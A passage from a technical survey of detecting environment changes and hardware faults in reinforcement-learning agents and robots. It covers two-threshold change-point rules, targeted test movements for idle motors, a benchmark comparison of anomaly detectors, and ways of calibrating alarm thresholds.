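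Whether this rule works for a dormant change depends on the statistic. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, but S still grows because a change becomes more probable with time. With these settings, the agent would investigate after 11 steps even with no sign of a change. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which Banerjee, Liu and How use when ρ is unknown, grows too, by 1 per step. They also allow CUSUM, but its sum would stay at zero, so the agent would never investigate.

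### Costs in a simulated warehouse

Banerjee, Liu and How tested the rule on a warehouse that orders stock each period. At an unknown time, demand changes from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform distribution with higher demand. Low stock hides this change. For example, a warehouse holding 3 items ends up empty whether demand is 3 or 12. The table gives average discounted costs over 1,000 runs. The "hidden-state solver" treats the current environment as a hidden variable and solves the resulting problem approximately, which takes much more computation.

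| Capacity | Cost per lost sale | Known change point | One threshold | Two thresholds | Hidden-state solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 4,688 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 2,677 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 |

Across all six settings tested, the second threshold cut costs by 8% to 11% in the larger warehouse and by 4% to 6% in the smaller one. This fits the theory, because the informative policy produced about three times as much information per step as the highest-reward policy in the larger warehouse, but at most 1.5 times as much in the smaller one.

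The comparison slightly favours two thresholds because the experimenters chose all the thresholds to minimise cost. One threshold is the special case A = B, so a well-tuned pair could hardly do worse than a single threshold. The rule also requires T₀ and T₁ in advance. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) relaxes this requirement to a finite list of possible changes and proves that its procedure is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare. However, the procedure minimises detection delay rather than lost reward.

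### Two thresholds without a model

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, by Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, extends the two-threshold rule to an agent that learns by Q-learning and has no transition model. A CUSUM on the rewards replaces S. To detect a fall in reward, it computes

W ← min(0, W + reward − μ + ησ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of normal rewards, and η sets how large a fall to tolerate. When W passes the lower threshold, the agent keeps the warehouse full, which reveals demand whatever its level. It pauses learning while it does this.

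Keeping the warehouse full made detection 2.9 to 5.3 times as fast as under the learned policy when demand rose, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast when demand fell. These figures use the better of the two tested values of η for each policy. In a complete test in which demand fell, the two-threshold agent earned an average of 264 after the change over 10,000 runs, compared with 185 for an agent with one threshold and 424 for one that knew the change point. An agent that ignored the change lost an average of 3,210.

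Better tuning might have helped more than the second threshold. In the full test, which used η = 0.92, the delay was 145 steps with two thresholds and 227 with one. In a separate test with the same fall in demand, lowering η to 0.7 cut the learned policy's delay from 228 to 53 steps, with almost the same false alarm rate.

The agent also can't detect a change from its rewards if the change doesn't affect them. It would find such a change only through the random actions that Q-learning still takes, here 5% of the time.

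### Test movements for idle motors

Kiet and Binh address faults that give no cause for suspicion. Their agent knows that it will get a new task but not which one, and it has a limited budget for tests beforehand. Random probing, such as DARLING's scheduled episodes, would eventually use every motor, but Kiet and Binh's method aims each test at one motor:

1. Before deployment, the agent predicts the response to a short pulse from each motor, both for a healthy robot and for one whose motor has an effectiveness of 0.35. The difference is the fault's signature, h.
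2. During operation, it picks the test with the greatest expected benefit for its cost, given which faults are likely and how much each would matter for future tasks.
3. It runs the test and subtracts the predicted healthy response from the actual one, which leaves a residual r. The matched score is S = (r · h) / ‖h‖.
4. It sorts the score into one of five bins and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault location, including "no fault".
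5. If the bin is more probable with the fault than without it, the agent also updates a separate estimate of the fault's severity.
6. After an alarm, it can run two more tests to improve the severity estimate.

Suppose the signature is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the residual is (0.9, 2.1, 1.8). The score is 8.7/3 = 2.9, close to the 3 that the predicted fault would give. If the fault had a 10% probability before the test, and a score in this bin is 12 times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability rises to 57%. The response is 97% of the predicted size, so the motor's effectiveness is about 1 − 0.97 × 0.65 = 0.37. A residual of (2, −1, 0) would score zero even though something is clearly wrong, so the method can miss faults that nobody modelled.

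The severity estimate never affects the alarm, the location probabilities or the choice of tests before the alarm. A poor model of severity can therefore lead to a bad repair but not to a false alarm.

To repair a policy, the agent multiplies the motor's commands by E[g]/E[g²], where E is the average over its beliefs about g. If it is certain that g = 0.35, the factor is 2.9. If 0.35 and 1 are equally likely, the factor is only 1.2. The agent uses the repaired policy for a task only if the predicted return, minus three standard deviations, is at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise uses a fallback. The delivery robot's fallback could be to ask a passer-by to press the lift button. In the main experiments, however, the fallback was the uncorrected normal policy, so these results don't show whether a cautious fallback would be safer.

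### Detection rates on simulated robots

The main experiments used six simulated bodies, with 250 trials per body. In 80% of trials, the effectiveness of one idle motor fell to 0.35. The target false alarm rate was 5% per trial. The table shows the share of faults detected. "Best other method" is the highest rate among the seven alternatives, which include random tests.

| Body | Idle motors | Random tests | Best other method | Kiet and Binh |
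|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24% | 16.5% |

The rate for Humanoid is low partly because the agent could run only about three to seven tests between the fault and the new task, too few to try 16 motors. On a group of four bodies, the detection rate rose from 20% with two tests to 69% with six.

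Better detection didn't always lead to better performance. On Ant, a method that detected 6% of faults had a slightly higher return than Kiet and Binh's, 0.977 against 0.973. On Hopper, their method had a return of 0.994 against 0.892 for the best alternative, although both detected 98.5% of faults. That advantage probably came from the severity estimate.

The predicted lower limits on return also failed more often than the intended maximum of 10% of the time. They failed 15% of the time on four of the bodies, and 27% of the time on two other simulated walkers tested at severities missing from the calibration data.

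The method assumes that there is at most one fault and that its response resembles the calibrated one. Across 11 simpler simulated systems, the method did best when the fault was at least as severe as the one used for calibration, and was about average for milder faults. Its severity estimates were biased for a battery pack, whose response depends on its charge. The tests also start from saved states of the simulator, which a real robot would have to reproduce.

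### Can a dormant change wait?

Probing is unnecessary when ordinary behaviour already exercises the parts that might fail. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a network to identify motor faults from a walking robot's recent observations, without test movements. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) monitors simulated robots for sensor faults, also without test movements. Its detector raised an alarm in 454 of 640 faulty episodes and in none of 64 fault-free ones. Walking uses the leg joints continually, so these results don't contradict the impossibility argument about idle joints.

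When ordinary behaviour isn't enough to reveal a change, a probe can reveal it without disturbing the system much. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives an example of a controlled system whose faults can't be reliably identified in normal operation. Adding a small test signal to the controller's target was enough to identify them, and the output stayed close to the target.

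Other probes use up time and energy, wear out parts or risk a collision. Kiet and Binh penalize each test step by a fixed 0.01, which doesn't reflect the difference between moving an arm at a charging dock and moving it in a crowded corridor. Stronger pulses gave more accurate severity estimates, but returns hardly improved beyond a medium strength, so a user needn't choose the strongest pulse.

Some bandit theorists argue that an agent can ignore many changes. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021), the agent needs to restart its exploration only when every action has accumulated a significant loss. If an unused lift breaks down, or becomes slightly faster than the usual one, the agent doesn't need to restart yet. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) similarly proves a regret bound that grows only with the number of times the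 best action changes. These results reduce the number of restarts, but the agent must still sometimes try other actions, because it loses reward from the moment an unseen improvement occurs.

A weak shoulder motor doesn't reduce reward until the robot needs its arm, so there is a stronger case for delaying the test. Suppose the robot goes upstairs once a week, the motor has a 0.1% chance of failing each day, a failure in the lift loses 200 units of reward, and a test loses 1. Without tests, the expected loss is about 1.4 units a week. Daily tests would lose 7 units a week, more than they could save. One test just before the trip loses 1 unit and is worthwhile if it reliably prevents the failure. But the robot can wait until then only if it learns about the trip early enough to test the arm and arrange an alternative. If an upstairs delivery can arrive without notice, the robot has to test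 the arm in advance or accept the risk.

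## Which detectors catch which changes

Even when a change leaves traces in the data, an agent's designer has to choose which data to monitor. Researchers who propose a detector test it on changes they chose themselves, so their papers rarely settle this question. Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench to compare detectors on the same recordings.

### Eight detectors and nine faults

In the experiment, a trained DQN policy that stays fixed flies a simulated lunar lander. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers, including the lander's position, velocity and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to the same 30 fault-free flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each fault. A flight lasts up to 500 steps and the fault begins at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it.

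For five of the faults, the experimenters edited recordings of normal flights, so the policy never reacted to the altered readings. They added noise, set readings to zero at random, shuffled some readings in time so that they no longer matched the others, shifted all the readings at once, or replaced them with readings up to ten steps old. The other four faults happened during the flight: an engine command stuck, every movement grew by a constant factor, every movement grew gradually over 200 steps, or movements grew only when the policy commanded the main engine.

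Earlier sections describe the methods behind six of the detectors. The time-series detector, like DEXTER, computes statistics from a moving window. The two not yet described are ensemble disagreement, which measures how much the predictions of several learned models differ, and Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast similar stretches of flight drift apart. Mittag and colleagues compute the AUROC by comparing scores from a faulty flight with scores from a fault-free flight at the same time steps.

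| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | FPR95 | Its steps to alarm | Fastest detector: steps (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 | Same |
| Sensor dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 | Same |
| Broken correlation | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 | Same |
| Sudden shift of readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 | Mahalanobis: 0.0 (0.981) |
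| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 | Time-series features: 73 (0.533) |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 | Mahalanobis: 32 (0.889) |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 | Time-series features: 27 (0.899) |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 | Time-series features: 81 (0.799) |
| Dynamics altered for one action | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 | CUSUM: 146 (0.470) |

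Most of these results fit what each detector measures. Noise and dropout change the statistics of a window, while scaled dynamics change the result of an action, which PEDM predicts. The result for the stuck engine is less obvious. PEDM receives the command the policy gave, not the one the engine carried out, so it can detect the fault only through wrong predictions. The kernel density detector did better because the craft soon ended up in unusual positions. It detected a consequence of the fault, which indicates little about the cause.

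The lowest AUROC in the table is partly due to how the benchmark labels its data. When only the main engine's effect changes, the benchmark labels every later step as faulty, including steps on which that engine is off. If the engine fired on 27% of these faulty steps, a detector that flagged all of those and nothing else would have an AUROC of only about 0.64.

### Good ranking, late alarms

PEDM has the highest average AUROC but is the slowest on average to raise an alarm. The table gives averages over the nine faults, except in the last column, which comes from flights with no fault.

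| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Steps to alarm | AUROC with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 | 0.675 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 | 0.642 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 | 0.376 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 | 0.669 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 | 0.457 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 | 0.661 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 | 0.812 |
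| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 | 0.637 |

The delays depend heavily on the thresholds. PEDM's threshold is the largest score among held-out normal transitions, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores. A flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, and PEDM never raised an alarm when the dynamics changed for a single action.

A strict threshold alone doesn't explain PEDM's delay of 297 steps. If its scores were Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.927 and a threshold that allows one false alarm per 10,000 steps would give an alarm in about 21 steps. PEDM's scores in the unchanged environment therefore probably include a few very large ones, perhaps from touchdowns, which are hard to predict one step ahead. A single such score in the held-out data raises the threshold for the whole flight.

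The short delays need as much caution. Mittag and colleagues count the first alarm after the fault begins, even if the detector was already raising alarms, and they give no false alarm rates for these thresholds. The time-series detector barely separated delayed readings from normal ones (AUROC 0.533), yet it raised an alarm after 73 steps on average. Most of those alarms were probably due to chance, so the detector may raise a false alarm about every 73 steps in normal flight. If so, its 27-step delay for scaled dynamics would reflect a real response, but its 81-step delay for gradual drift would be no shorter than expected by chance.

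Running CUSUM on PEDM's scores would be an obvious improvement. CUSUM's results depend on which numbers it sums, so its poor AUROC here isn't evidence against combining the two.

### A score of 0.812 with no fault

During a normal flight, the craft descends, slows and lands, so a detector's late scores can differ from its early ones even when nothing is wrong. To measure this, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free flights, labelled everything after step 166 as faulty and computed the AUROC. A detector unaffected by time would score about 0.5, but Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812.

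Comparing the late part of each faulty flight with its early part makes Lyapunov divergence look better than it is. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.901 by this comparison, but 0.539 against fault-free scores from the same time steps. PEDM fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The early-late comparison would make the kernel density detector look worse than it is, because its scores tend to fall during a normal flight. On fault-free flights, the comparison gave it an AUROC of 0.376.

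Subtracting the bias, measured as PEDM's excess over 0.5 on fault-free flights, is too crude. It would lower PEDM's score to about 0.76, well below the 0.874 from the matched comparison. But matching requires a second, fault-free flight with the same random seed. A delivery robot can't rerun the same morning without the fault, so in use its threshold has to allow for normal variation over the day.

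### Smaller changes

The main comparison tests each fault at one size, and there is no common scale for comparing the size of a ten-step delay with that of a given amount of noise. Some of the difference between "easy" and "hard" faults may therefore come from the sizes the experimenters chose. For scaled dynamics, they also measured PEDM's performance at different sizes.

| Movement per step, relative to normal | AUROC | FPR95 |
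|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The AUROC of 0.927 in the main comparison was measured on a craft that moves more than twice as far per step as it should. When the craft moves 1.15 times as far as it should, a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps would also flag about 70% of normal ones. A robot whose wheels slip by a few percent is closer to this second case.

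Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the benchmark. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one environment with eight readings and one frozen policy, and none of the nine faults changes the reward.

### Does the ranking hold elsewhere?

PEDM does not keep its lead on the robot arms and the cart-and-pole task on which Aljaafari and colleagues tested it. It was weak at detecting correlated noise, and it also had an AUROC of 0.50 on Pusher, an arm that pushes an object, when a fault rescaled the arm's actions. DEEDEE scored 0.85 for the minor version of this fault and 0.76 for the severe one. On Reacher, PEDM scored 0.56 and DEXTER 0.88 when the mass of the arm changed severely. Two general-purpose change-point detectors from statistics scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for correlated noise on Reacher.

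Statistics from a short window of observations did well in both studies, so they are a better default than PEDM's one-step predictions. A detector still needs more than one such statistic. For the uncorrelated faults on Reacher, DEEDEE's similarity measure alone scored 0.50 to 0.55, and the window's mean alone scored 0.63 to 0.70.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried their pixel-by-pixel comparison with DreamerV2. In the DeepMind Control tasks, its false positive rate averaged at most 0.01, as low as that of their inequality. The inequality was faster for seven of the eight noise settings, but the pixel comparison was faster for all four changes in friction. For example, it detected lower friction in Walker after 2.4 steps, compared with 17.3 for the inequality. The experimenters tuned the pixel comparison's threshold for each task, which gave it a slight advantage.

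How a detector combines its prediction errors also affects which changes it catches. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, had a trained DreamerV3 agent predict observations and rewards 16 steps ahead and averaged the errors. This detected most changes, but some were indistinguishable from noise in the average even though individual readings had clearly changed. A change such as stronger gravity tends to cause small errors in many readings, while a faulty joint causes large errors in a few.

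A designer who expects both large shifts in single readings and small shifts across all of them needs to test each reading separately as well as their average. Suppose a robot has 20 independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a joint fault shifts one reading by 5, the average moves by only 1.1 of its own standard deviations. Separate tests would catch the fault easily, since limiting false alarms to one per 10,000 steps takes a threshold of only 4.4 for 20 tests, compared with 3.7 for one. If a change in gravity shifts every reading by 1, the average moves by 4.5 of its standard deviations, while no single reading looks unusual.

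Domberg and Schildbach's robot arm also shows why a constant threshold can fail. When they tripled the gear ratio of its elbow, the observation error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. Earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up a ball normally, the error had peaked at about 1.5.

### Reward changes and learning agents

Few direct comparisons of detectors include a changed reward function. Domberg and Schildbach monitored the reward error, but they changed only the dynamics or applied a push. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, its reward error fell slightly, while in the simulated version it rose slightly. Wibowo and colleagues included reward changes in their framework, but compared how well agents adapt, not how well detectors work. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested reward and transition streams separately, but judged the result by the reward the agent earned.

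Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran a small study in which two agents were still learning. The study's detector, PPR, responded about as quickly to the moved reward as to the changed colours, so an alarm based on the return gives little indication of which change occurred.

In the reward experiment, PPR raised about 12 alarms after the change, hardly more than before it, so someone reading the list of alarms could not tell which one marked the change.

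Whether the agent is still learning can also affect which signal is usable. Zollicoffer and colleagues got good results from one-step surprise with a frozen agent. With an agent that kept learning, Yang found one-step surprise on new transitions too weak and noisy, and monitored the world model's training loss instead. The studies also used different tasks and versions of Dreamer, so learning may not be the only reason their results differ.

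### Setting a threshold from a tolerated false alarm rate

A designer can compare detectors fairly by giving them all the same false alarm rate. *Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection for robot arms, follows this principle by calibrating the thresholds of competing methods on the same successful runs and at the same significance levels. The procedure works for any score, including a CUSUM sum:

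1. Choose the largest acceptable probability α of a false alarm per episode. If each working day of the delivery robot is an episode, one false alarm a month means α = 1/30.
2. Run the detector on n clean episodes that played no part in fitting it, and record the highest score in each.
3. Sort these n maxima and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

This is conformal prediction applied to whole days instead of single transitions. On days like the recorded ones, it limits the probability of any false alarm to α, even if scores within a day are correlated. With α = 1/30, the robot needs at least 29 clean days, and with exactly 29 the threshold is the highest score recorded. A rate of one false alarm a year would require 364 clean days, or about 37 from each of ten similar robots. The 30 flights in OOD-RL-Bench couldn't support a rate below about 3% per flight,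 even if none of them were needed for fitting.

The guarantee is an average over possible sets of clean days. With only 29 days, there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 10% per day, three times the target. More clean days would reduce that chance. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces the influence of any one split by setting thresholds on 32 random halves of the clean runs and averaging them.

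A constant threshold has to be high enough for the hardest part of the day. *ReAP* (2026), which monitors robot arms, notes that normal scores differ between moving freely, touching an object, grasping it and putting it down. It therefore tests thresholds that vary with elapsed time, with the fraction of the task completed, or with the stage of the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of its clean runs to find the mean score at each step and the rest to find how far a whole run normally strays from that mean. The threshold at step t then has the form

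mean score at t + h × typical spread at t

where h is large enough that only a fraction α of clean runs ever cross the line. Suppose the robot's scores have a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 in the corridor, and a mean of 6 and a spread of 2 in the lobby. With h = 3, the thresholds are 3.5 and 12. A constant threshold of 12 would miss a corridor score of 5, although it is six spreads above normal.

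Taking a separate percentile at each step instead limits false alarms per step but not per episode. Römer and colleagues compared the options for their robot failure detector, FIPER, and averaged their results over values of α from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's highest score | 59% | 13% |
| Varying, with a limit per run | 72% | 16% |
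| Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% |

Even the first two flagged a larger share of successful runs than the average α of 5.5%, probably because some successful runs involved altered objects and the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration.

When there are too few clean data to set the alarm threshold, a designer can calculate it with a formula, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does. Its monitor adds up evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds and, in the simplest version, raises an alarm when the sum reaches ln(1/α). To allow one false alarm in 30 episodes, the threshold is 3.4. The limit on false alarms holds only if the assumptions behind the evidence are correct. The real rate can be far from the nominal one. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva used a significance level of 0.0002, which suggests four false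 alarms in 20,000 tests, but they got about 300 with averaged returns.

A designer who runs several detectors to cover different changes, and responds to an alarm from any of them, has to divide the tolerated false alarm rate between them. With three detectors and a total of one false alarm a month, each can raise one every three months. By the first-order rule, making a CUSUM's false alarm rate three times lower adds only about two steps to its detection delay if the errors shift by one standard deviation.

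These thresholds also go out of date. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot as reasons to recalibrate. But recalibrating on recent data, like using a moving window, can hide gradual changes such as tyre wear. Keeping the scores from the original clean days and occasionally comparing new scores with them would reveal the wear. If the agent is still learning, even the original data are a poor reference because they come from an older policy. Yang leaves for future work how to calibrate a detector to a target false alarm rate while the agent is learning.
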